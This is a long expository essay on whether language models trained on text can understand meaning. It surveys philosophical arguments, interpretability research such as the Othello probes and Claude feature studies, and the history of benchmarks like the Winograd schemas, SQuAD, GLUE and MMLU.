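Several critics argue that nothing can learn meaning from text alone. If they are right, more text would not have helped the companies that built chatbots. Hinton teased such critics in a lecture in March 2017. His group had trained a network to predict the next character of Wikipedia, so it had only ever received characters. Hinton told the audience that most philosophers would deny that such a system could work out the meaning of life, but that he had some data. The group gave the network the words "The meaning of life is", and from ten attempts Hinton picked the best continuation, "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction".

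Philosophers, linguists and AI researchers have made the serious arguments on this question. Some conclude that a text-trained system will make particular mistakes, a claim anyone can check. Others accept that it might answer perfectly but still deny that it understands.

### The Chinese room

Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) responded to programs from Yale that answered questions about short stories. In a typical story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp and he storms out without paying. If asked whether the man ate the hamburger, such a program would answer no, although the story doesn't say.

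Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the batches are background facts, a story and questions about it, and the symbols he hands back are answers. He supposes that the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. His argument is:

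1. In the room, Searle does everything a computer does when it runs the program.
2. Searle does not understand Chinese.
3. A computer that runs the program has nothing relevant that Searle lacks.
4. Therefore, running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle's argument doesn't depend on which program the computer runs, so if it works, it also applies to a language model with a trillion weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes his reason for the third premise: "no computer, qua computer, has anything the man does not have".

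The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system might understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He argued that he would then contain the whole system but still not understand Chinese.

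That last step is doubtful, because a process in someone's head can have abilities the person is unaware of. Suppose Searle memorised rules that, unknown to him, encoded chess positions as squiggles. The process would play good chess without his knowing it. Searle objects that a separate Chinese-speaking subsystem would know only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle", but whether it would know more is the point in dispute.

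The size of the task is also a reason to distrust the intuition. A language model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 70 billion multiplications to produce one token. If Searle did one multiplication a second without stopping, each token would take him more than 2,000 years. Few people have reliable intuitions about what a process like that could understand.

Searle's argument assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so no conversation could refute it. In 2010 he said his conclusion concerned consciousness and intentionality (the capacity of a mental state to be about something). He also argued that cameras would not help, because their signals would reach the man as more symbols.

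### Symbol grounding

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, turned part of Searle's worry into a research problem in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). Grounding is the link between words and the things, perceptions or actions they are about. Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Someone who already speaks another language might decipher it, but someone with no first language would go endlessly from one meaningless entry to the next.

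1. A system made only of symbols explains each symbol by means of other symbols.
2. A symbol has a meaning of its own only if it connects, directly or through other symbols, to something that is not a symbol.
3. Therefore, the symbols in such a system mean something only to the people who interpret them.

Harnad thought that only some words needed their own link to the senses. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from a description.

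In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), Piantadosi and Hill reject the second premise, arguing that a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to other concepts. For example, a small piece of sticky paper is a postage stamp because of its connection with letters, payment and the post office. People can also understand "unicorn" without having encountered one. Language models are well placed to learn such relationships because words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings, an idea that Schüle traces to the linguist Zellig Harris in 1954.

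A word's role among other words may not capture all of its meaning, however. A system could place orange correctly between red and yellow and still be unable to say which patch of paint is red. Patel and Pavlick tested how much is missing in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They showed text-only models a few examples of a word such as "left" in a small grid drawn with text characters, then asked about related words such as "right". They did the same with colour names and the numeric codes computers use for colours. Smaller models struggled, but the largest version of GPT-3 correctly used several words for which it had seen no example.

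This result fits Harnad's zebra example rather well. GPT-3 had apparently learned from text how the directions relate, so a few fixed points were enough for it to place others. But the grids and colour codes were themselves text, so the experiment tested how easily a model could be grounded without actually grounding it in perception.

### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two computational linguists, made the argument about language models specifically in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which messages tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of the speakers.

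Small talk goes well. Then the other speaker writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has no idea what a bear or a stick is, so it cannot help.

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to what a speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language.
2. Text contains the expressions but not the intentions or the outside things.
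3. Therefore, a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots give sensible advice. That counts against the story as a forecast, but it is weaker evidence against the argument, because a language model has much more information than the octopus, which has read only two people's messages. The model's training text includes survival guides, accounts of bear attacks and instructions for sharpening sticks.

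This difference also suggests the best reply, which is that the people who wrote those texts were grounded. Someone who has met a bear chooses words partly because of what the bear did, so patterns in the words carry information about bears. A model that predicts such texts well might recover some of that information without any contact with bears. Whether networks do this or learn only surface patterns is an empirical question.

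### The stochastic parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues gave the sceptical view its most famous name. Much of the paper is about other dangers of large models, such as their energy use and the prejudices in their training text. On meaning, they argue that a language model works by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how likely they are to occur together.

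1. Training rewards a model only for predicting which words go together.
2. A model can do this by combining word patterns, without reference to meaning.
3. Therefore, its text has no meaning behind it, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

The conclusion does not follow, because the second premise is only about what a model could do. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the training objective does not specify how a network meets it. Keller and Eisenmann likewise think that sceptics misunderstand what optimisation can produce. For example, evolution selects only for survival and reproduction, yet it has produced eyes.

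This reply does not refute the weaker claim that fluent text alone is poor evidence of understanding. If that claim is right, the way to find out whether a system understands is to examine its internal workings or test it on tasks where familiar patterns don't help.

### LeCun's table

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the critics' clearest prediction in a January 2022 podcast interview with Lex Fridman. He gave the example of pushing a table with an object on it. Everybody knows that the object moves too, but LeCun believed that no text in the world explained this, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.

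1. People seldom write down basic facts about the physical world, because everyone knows them.
2. A system cannot learn what its training data leave out.
3. Therefore, a model trained only on text will lack basic physical knowledge, whatever its size.

GPT-4, released about a year later, could answer the question easily. LeCun may have been right that nobody had written the fact down. But people have written about waiters who carry glasses on trays and cups that slide off tables in rough seas, and a model can combine such passages. So the second premise is false if "leave out" means only that no sentence states the fact.

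In 2024 LeCun offered a numerical version. He estimated that a large model reads about 10¹³ tokens of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and he put the flow of data from the eyes at 20 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

So the child has received more than fifty times as much data. This is a poor measure of knowledge, because one moment of vision is almost the same as the next, whereas writers leave out most repetition. Still, LeCun had a point that some things are hard to learn from text. Keller and Eisenmann link the models' errors about transparent bags of popcorn to their never having seen a transparent bag.

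The leading models no longer learn only from text. Keller and Eisenmann explain that many can turn images, sound or video into tokens and process them along with words. A model can then link the word "bear" to photographs of bears, which partly meets Harnad's demand. Searle would still object that the new tokens, like the words, are symbols without meaning to the model.

| Argument | Failure it predicts | What happened |
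|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | None | No test of behaviour can bear on it |
| Symbol grounding | None in conversation; trouble connecting words with things | GPT-3 needed only a few examples for some words; newer models also train on images |
| Octopus | Useless advice in unfamiliar situations | GPT-2 failed with the bear; later models succeed, but have read about bears |
| Stochastic parrot, strong version | Failure wherever stored word patterns do not fit | Wrong in some cases where researchers could check, right in others |
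| LeCun's table | No basic physical knowledge at any size | Wrong about the table; some gaps in knowledge were real |

### A board inside a network

The cleanest test of whether a network can work out what a record describes from the record alone uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves such as "E3, D3, C5" doesn't include these changes, so a reader can't look up a disc's colour in the list.

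Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million such lists, taken from games of random legal moves. The network had 60 "words", one for each square on which a player can place a disc, and received no description of the board or the rules. After training, its top choice for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

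The network might have memorised games. To check, Li and colleagues trained another copy after removing every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on games that began with C5 was still only 0.02%. Different orders of moves can lead to the same position, so some of the positions in these games may have occurred in training. But the network had received only moves, and these sequences were new.

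Li and colleagues then looked for the board inside the network. They used a probe, a small separate network trained to predict a fact from another network's internal numbers. Their best probe got the state of a square wrong 1.7% of the time. A powerful enough probe might compute the board from traces of the moves even if the network didn't represent it, so they also tried probes on an untrained network, where the error rate was about 26%.

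Even so, information can be present in a network without affecting what it does. Li and colleagues edited the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move it included and each legal move it missed as an error. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12. Errors also fell, from 2.59 to 0.06, on boards that no legal game can reach, so the network could not have taken the right moves from a memorised game.

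Beckmann and Queloz retell an analogy of Li's. A crow outside a window hears two friends call out their Othello moves, and begins to call out legal moves itself. The friends find seeds on the crow's perch, laid out like their board. They rearrange the seeds, and the crow's next call is legal only on the rearranged board. It is then hard to maintain that the crow is merely repeating sounds.

The simplest kind of probe, which looks for a single direction in the internal numbers, had failed, with error rates above 20%. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this was because the network records discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Simple probes for "mine" and "yours" were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could also flip a disc by adding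 one vector to the internal numbers, the same sort of arithmetic as in the Paris-Rome sum, and this left 0.10 errors per position.

The result holds for other networks too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. They report matching the models' internal representations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, and finding that the models had learned similar features of the board.

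This result refutes the claim that learning to predict sequences can never produce more than a list of surface patterns. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary language. A list of Othello moves determines the whole board, whereas a newspaper report of a fire leaves out nearly everything about the fire. Othello also has exact rules and only three possible states for each square, but nobody can write down an equally exact description of the situation discussed in a conversation about a divorce.

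### Features shared between languages

Researchers have also found representations of concepts in ordinary language models. These are hard to isolate because one artificial neuron usually helps represent many concepts. Researchers therefore often train an extra network to rewrite a layer's activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which can be active at a time. They then read the texts that activate each feature to work out what it stands for.

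Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The feature, one of millions in the model, responded strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages and in photographs, but at most weakly to other bridges. When the researchers set it to ten times its usual maximum and asked about Claude's physical form, the model replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." The feature therefore affected what the model wrote and did not merely correlate with the bridge.

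Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how features affect each other. They built an approximate copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features, used it to draw a diagram of the steps that led to an answer, and then tested the diagram by suppressing or activating features in the original model.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a test in which Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, while other features determined the language of the answer. The paper reports both language-specific and language-independent circuits, and says the language-independent ones are more prominent in Haiku than in a smaller, less capable model.

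This is close to the language-independent thought vector that Hinton hoped for in 2014. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues at Google had found earlier signs of one in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (November 2016). They trained a single network on several language pairs, adding a word at the start of each sentence to specify the target language.

The network could then translate between Portuguese and Spanish, though it had seen each of them only alongside English. It scored 24.75 BLEU, compared with 31.50 for a network trained directly on Portuguese and Spanish and 30.91 for translating through English. So the network had learned something that carried over between languages, but this was not yet a good substitute for training on Portuguese-Spanish examples.

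Johnson and colleagues also plotted the internal vectors for 74 sentences, each in English, Japanese and Korean. The vectors mostly grouped by sentence rather than by language. In a second network, some of the vectors for one language lay apart from the rest, and translations of those sentences tended to be worse.

Hinton's expectation was therefore partly right. Networks represent some meanings in a form that several languages share, and chatbots do so without the 25 matching translations he had in mind. But much of the processing is still specific to each language, and the shared part is a changing collection of features spread over many words and layers, so no single list of numbers corresponds to "the thought".

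### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues used rhyming couplets to test whether a language model, which produces one word at a time, prepares for later words. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line that ended in "a starving rabbit".

Features for the rhyming words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the first word of the second line, rather than only when it reached the last word and had to rhyme. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" instead changed the probabilities for the last word. The same edit had no effect at any other point in the line. Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their method may have missed the features.

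For the question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they also replaced the features for Texas with features for California. The model then answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", which shows that the intermediate step influenced the answer. However, the diagram also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, and the two routes operated in parallel.

### Shortcuts and unexplained mechanisms

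A network can change from one method to another during training. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so that 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. At first the network got every training example right and most new ones wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. It had gone from working like LOOK-UP to working like EQUATION, the two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls.

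The formula it found uses angles. The network turns each number into a position on a circle, combines the positions of a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is how many times faster than normal the circle turns. For the right answer the angle is zero, or a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1. An answer that is wrong by one still gets 0.998 when k = 1, which is too close to be safe, but it gets −0.61 when k = 40. The network added up five different values of k, and only the right answer scored well on all of them. It learned this only when the training also penalised large weights, which made memorising costly.

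Large language models are less tidy. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining one mechanism that put the sum at around 92 with others that worked out its final digits, giving 95. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, Claude used one pathway that favoured sports in general and another that led from his name to basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which they include memorised text and shortcuts that work only because two things often occur together.

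A model that has a reliable mechanism for a task may still give answers shaped by less reliable ones. Beckmann and Queloz cite researchers who found a circuit that correctly identified whether a conclusion followed from its premises, but other mechanisms that responded to the plausibility of the statements could override it. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its statements were implausible, as in "All apples are vegetation, and all vegetation is an institution, so some apples are institutions." People also find such arguments harder to accept, but when told to ignore the content, they often can.

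Even the Othello network uses shortcuts. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where it computed the complete board, and did so more often towards the end. As the board fills, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. Later work found rules that apply only to particular squares, and neurons that track how far the game has progressed.

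No full account of how a chatbot works is available. Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases show only a small part of what the model does. The examples they published are the ones that worked, so they show that a mechanism exists but not how often the model uses it. Someone who relies on the model's answers would need to know how often.

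### Beckmann and Queloz, Hinton and Marcus

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three abilities that they count as understanding. A model may connect different descriptions of the same thing, as with the Golden Gate Bridge. It may keep track of a changing situation, as with the Othello board. And it may find the principle behind many separate facts, as with the sums on the clock. They conclude that language models can do all three, but in an alien way, because the mechanisms behind these abilities work alongside many shallow shortcuts. A person who answers a hundred questions well has usually grasped something that will help with the next one, but they argue that we can be much less sure of this with a language model.

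Hinton calls the stochastic parrot argument "complete nonsense" and thinks that anyone who regularly uses a chatbot knows that it understands language. This is an odd argument for him to make, because in 2014 he warned that ELIZA had fooled its users in just this way. Experiments on the models' internal workings are better evidence for his view than users' impressions are. By June 2026 he was also saying that current AI systems are conscious, a separate claim that none of these experiments tests.

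Gary Marcus disagrees with Hinton mainly about reliability. In *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, he went through Hinton's 2023 television interview line by line. When Hinton argued that predicting the next word requires understanding, Marcus replied that he could make decent predictions just by looking up the most similar sentence in a big enough database, and that he could do this with Ancient Greek without understanding it. He conceded that language models do more than look things up, but thought that their silly errors ruled out understanding in any deep sense. He gave the example of a model that had learned who Tom Cruise's mother was but could not name her son.

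In a June 2025 essay, *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models of the world*, Marcus restated the objection in terms of world models. He pointed out that chatbots could recite the rules of chess and still make illegal moves. This is compatible with the Othello results, because keeping track of the board helps a network far more when it is trained only on 20 million games than when chess is a tiny part of its training. But it does show that finding a world model in one network doesn't guarantee that another has one.

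Hinton and Marcus could therefore agree about every experiment and still disagree about what counts as understanding. Hinton thinks an occasional blunder doesn't disprove understanding in a machine, just as it doesn't in a person. Marcus won't say a system understands until it gets simple things right every time. Masley (2026) observes in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that people who deny that AI can think often infer that it will never discover anything new. The mathematical proofs of 2026 show that this inference is wrong, whichever meaning of "understand" one prefers.

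## What happened to the tests of reading and common sense?

Hinton and Marcus disagree about what a machine's mistakes prove, but neither doubts that machines now read a great deal correctly. In 1960 Bar-Hillel, one of the first researchers in machine translation, thought that no possible program could correctly interpret the sentence "The box was in the pen." In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) put the sentence in a children's story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finally finds it. A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and fluent readers pick the enclosure without noticing the ambiguity.

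Bar-Hillel argued that readers can tell which kind of "pen" is meant because they know the usual sizes of things. A toy box fits into a playpen but not a writing pen. No translation program of the time had this knowledge, and looking at neighbouring words could not replace it. A program that read "pen" as a writing tool whenever "inkstand" was nearby would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

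When Bar-Hillel's colleagues heard this, they usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that it would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". He added that people know endlessly many facts. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer these facts when they need them. Bar-Hillel could imagine a machine doing the same, but he knew of no serious proposal for one.

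He admitted that such sentences might be rare in scientific articles, but if they turned up even occasionally, someone would have to check the output. He therefore recommended building machines that helped translators, which was sound advice for decades. But he was wrong that no "imaginable" program could read the sentence, because today's chatbots read it easily. He had assumed that people would have to supply the knowledge, but language models learn it from text. The sentence no longer works as a test, because it is so famous that the training text includes it along with the explanation.

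### Levesque's replacement for the Turing test

Around 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed a whole collection of such problems. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, give this example:

*The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big.*

Given the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", the machine must say what is too big. The answer is the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", the answer becomes the suitcase. Hector Levesque called such a pair a Winograd schema, after Terry Winograd, who wrote SHRDLU. Winograd published a pair in 1972 in which councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it.

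Because the schemas come in pairs, a program that ignores the changed word would do no better than guessing. For example, a program that always picks the first thing mentioned gets one twin of every pair right and the other wrong. The test uses only one twin from each pair, chosen at random, so this program would score about 50%. Levesque and colleagues also rejected pairs in which the changed word gives the answer away, as in "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant". They hoped the schemas would be "Google-proof", meaning that access to a huge amount of text would not help much.

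They offered the schemas as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine can dodge questions with jokes and has to lie about things like its height. In their test, a machine has to choose an answer, which a computer can mark.

Good schemas were hard to write. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour. The standard collection has only 273 sentences.

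### From guessing to 90%

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in New York in 2016. Under NYU's *Updated Winograd Schema Challenge Contest Rules*, the first team to score 90% in both rounds would win $25,000. The first round had 60 questions about ambiguous pronouns in passages from books, and the second was to have 60 schemas, which are harder to collect. Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz (2016), in *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, tested a larger set of questions on 21 people, mostly computer science students. The participants gave the intended answer 91% of the time, and the organisers kept questions on which nearly everyone had agreed.

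Four teams entered six programs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Winograd Schema Challenge Results*, they scored between 32% and 58%, and guessing would have scored 44%, since some questions had more than two possible answers. NYU's *The Winograd Schema Challenge* credits the best score to Quan Liu of the University of Science and Technology of China. Liu's program got 35 questions right, about nine more than guessing would. No program qualified for the second round, so none attempted the schemas. Charles Ortiz, one of the organisers, told IEEE Spectrum that he did not expect anyone to pass at the next contest, which was planned for 2018 but never held.

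Language models then raised scores sharply within a year. A model can tackle a schema by putting each noun in place of the pronoun and comparing the probabilities of the results. It should give "because the trophy is too big" a higher probability than "because the suitcase is too big". In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the standard collection with a language model given extra training on pronoun problems. In November *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) reported 90.1%. In an earlier trial, 403 crowdworkers, people paid to do small online tasks, had averaged 92.1%.

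Sakaguchi and colleagues got this result by training RoBERTa, a transformer from Facebook, on about 40,000 schema-like sentences written by crowdworkers. The researchers suspected that the result overstated the model's common sense. People who write test items unknowingly fall into habits that a network can learn. In one item, a monkey loves playing with balls but ignores blocks "because he found them exciting". "Loves" and "exciting" are both positive, so a model can pick the balls just by matching the tone of the words.

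The researchers removed such items by training simple classifiers to predict the answers from RoBERTa's internal vectors and discarding the items these classifiers usually got right. On the remaining items, the best model scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. *WinoWhat* (2025) reports a score of 87.5% for GPT-4.

### Did passing the test require common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the challenge's creators, concluded that the schemas were easy for people and easy to mark but did not adequately test common sense. The creators had assumed that a machine would need common sense to work out what such pronouns refer to, because people use it to do so. A model trained on pronoun problems may be able to use the fact that small things fit into large ones to choose between two nouns, but not to plan how to load a van.

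The doubts about the test were older than the success. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that clever engineers would find tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. The doubts may still look like moving the goalposts, because in 2016 Ortiz told IEEE Spectrum that a convincing winner would have shown "a significant amount of commonsense knowledge".

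The objection is convincing for the systems of 2019, which were trained specifically for the task and could do little else. It is weaker for chatbots, which can explain why the trophy doesn't fit and suggest a bigger suitcase. Kocijan and colleagues themselves suggested testing common sense with free-form questions about longer documents, which chatbots now answer routinely. Hinton did not specify a test for his May 2015 forecast about common sense. The schemas were the closest thing to an agreed test, and machines came within two points of the crowdworkers' score four and a half years after his forecast.

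### SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE

Systems beat the tests of reading just as quickly. For the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*), Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write over 100,000 questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia. To answer "What causes precipitation to fall?", for example, a system has to pick out the word "gravity" from a paragraph containing the phrase "falls under gravity".

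The main score, F1, gives partial credit. If P is the share of the system's words that belong to the correct answer, and R is the share of the correct answer that the system found, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the correct answer is "within a cloud" and the system picks only "cloud". The scoring ignores "a", so precision is 1, recall is ½ and F1 is 0.67.

For the human baseline, the researchers collected at least three people's answers to each test question and scored one against the others. People therefore lost points when they understood the text but chose slightly different words from it. Rajpurkar and colleagues first reported 86.8%, and then 91.2% for the revised version, SQuAD 1.1. *NewsQA* (2016) used another method and got only 80.7%. The choice of method made a bigger difference than machines' roughly four-point lead over people by 2020.

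According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), machines passed the human baseline on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018. A harder version, SQuAD 2.0, was already out by then. It added over 50,000 questions that the accompanying paragraph does not answer, so systems had to learn when to abstain. Machines passed the human baseline on that version in March 2019, ten months after its release.

*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine tasks in order to reward general skill. The task in one item is to determine whether the sentence about the councillors implies that the demonstrators feared violence. *Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured the human baseline by giving crowdworkers brief instructions and 20 practice items for each task, then taking the majority answer of five people. This produced an average score of 87.1. The best model scored 83.9 in late May 2019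 and 88.4 by early July.

The models had far more training than the people they were compared with. Models beat people by about nine points of accuracy at deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, a task with 364,000 training examples. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT, a Google language model, to 500 training examples per task, its average over all nine tasks fell from 80.5 to 68.5, while people scored higher with much less practice.

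*SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) consists of eight harder tasks. In one item, the model reads that Dana Reeve, the widow of the actor Christopher Reeve, has died of lung cancer, and must decide whether it follows that Christopher Reeve had an accident. He did have one, but the text doesn't mention it, so the correct answer is no. A model that relies on what it remembers about him will get this wrong.

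The human baseline on SuperGLUE was 89.8. For most tasks, it came from crowdworkers who answered 100 items, with the majority answer of five workers used for each item. *DeBERTa* (2020) reports a score of 89.9 for a single model on 29 December 2020, and 90.3 for several models combined about a week later.

### MMLU and its estimated experts

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. In one question, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps, and the test-taker must work out that 42 baps equal 40 daps.

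Crowdworkers scored 34.5% on the test, where guessing gives 25%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. They used the scores of candidates at the 95th percentile in real exams, and "an educated guess" where they had no such scores. Nobody is an expert in all 57 subjects, so the estimate is for an imaginary team with a specialist in each.

GPT-3 had already beaten the crowdworkers in 2020, with 43.9%. *Gemini* (2023) reported that Google's Gemini Ultra had scored 90.04%, up from a previous best of 86.4% and 0.24 points above the expert estimate. That margin is about 34 of the 14,079 questions, which means little when the expert estimate is partly a guess. MMLU also measures knowledge more than reading. Many fluent speakers could understand a question about which blood vessel a surgeon had damaged but not know the answer.

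By 2025 the leading models scored in the low nineties on MMLU, and errors in the test made further gains hard to interpret. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) estimated that about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on all the virology questions that the researchers had checked, but first after they removed the faulty ones.

| Test | Human baseline | Comparison group | When machines passed it | Top score as the test lost its use |
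|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 92.1 | 403 crowdworkers | Nearly, in November 2019 | 90.1 (2019) |
| SQuAD 1.1 | 91.2 | Crowdworkers, scored against each other | September 2018 | 95.4 (2020) |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 89.5 | Majority of several crowdworkers | March 2019 | 93.0 (2020) |
| GLUE | 87.1 | Majority of five crowdworkers | By July 2019 | 88.4 (2019) |
| SuperGLUE | 89.8 | Mostly a majority of five crowdworkers | December 2020 | 90.3 (2021) |
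| MMLU | 34.5 | Crowdworkers | 2020 | Low nineties (2025) |
| MMLU | 89.8 | Experts, partly estimated | December 2023 | Low nineties (2025) |

### Rules of thumb and distracting sentences

A model can score well on a test by following a crude rule that happens to work on most of the items. In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen found such a rule in models trained for one of GLUE's tasks, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In the training examples, a second sentence that reuses the words of the first usually follows from it. Their test, HANS, includes pairs such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", where the second sentence reuses the words of the first but reverses the meaning. BERT and the other models mostly answered that the second sentence followed, so they scored far below chance on such pairs.

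Two years earlier, Robin Jia and Percy Liang had added distracting sentences to SQuAD paragraphs. In one example, the question was which quarterback was 38 years old in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer in the paragraph was John Elway. After they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across 16 systems, the added sentences cut the average F1 score from 75% to 36%.

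Later models are much harder to distract, but irrelevant text can still mislead them. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues added irrelevant remarks to mathematics problems for reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. One remark, that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The models made few errors to begin with, so most answers were still right, whereas the SQuAD systems' scores fell by half.

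### How much of a schema does a model need?

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, looked for shortcuts in the Winograd schemas. They trained RoBERTa on the WinoGrande sentences and tested it on the original collection, then removed parts of each test sentence. Without the nouns, the trophy example became "doesn't fit into because it is too large". Another version kept only "because it is too large". RoBERTa still had to choose between the trophy and the suitcase, which no person could sensibly do from these fragments.

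| What RoBERTa received | Single sentences right | Both twins right |
|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 89.7% | 79.4% |
| The sentence without the two nouns | 60.7% | 40.4% |
| Only the part with the pronoun | 64.9% | 33.9% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% |

RoBERTa did clearly better than chance on the fragments, although they should have left it guessing. Evidently, some items can be answered without the full sentence. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The roof is the easy guess because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Other researchers had already found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273.

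As a rough estimate, suppose a model can tell the answer from clues in the fragment for a share s of the items and guesses the rest. It will score s + (1 − s)/2 on average, so a score of 64.9% gives s ≈ 0.30. The same formula gives s ≈ 0.79 for whole sentences, so the clues in these fragments account for well under half of RoBERTa's advantage over guessing.

RoBERTa got 10.3% of single sentences wrong and failed on 20.6% of twin pairs, exactly twice the rate. That is possible only if it never got both twins wrong. Whenever it failed, it chose the same noun for both, as if changing "large" to "small" made no difference. But in nearly four fifths of the pairs it changed its answer correctly, which a rule that ignores the changed word cannot do.

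Elazar and colleagues also tested models with no special training on schemas. They replaced the pronoun with the right noun and hid the changed word, so the model had to choose between "large" and "small" to complete "the trophy is too". When the models had to get both twins right to score, they did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that RoBERTa had acquired much of its apparent common sense from the 40,000 training examples rather than from general text.

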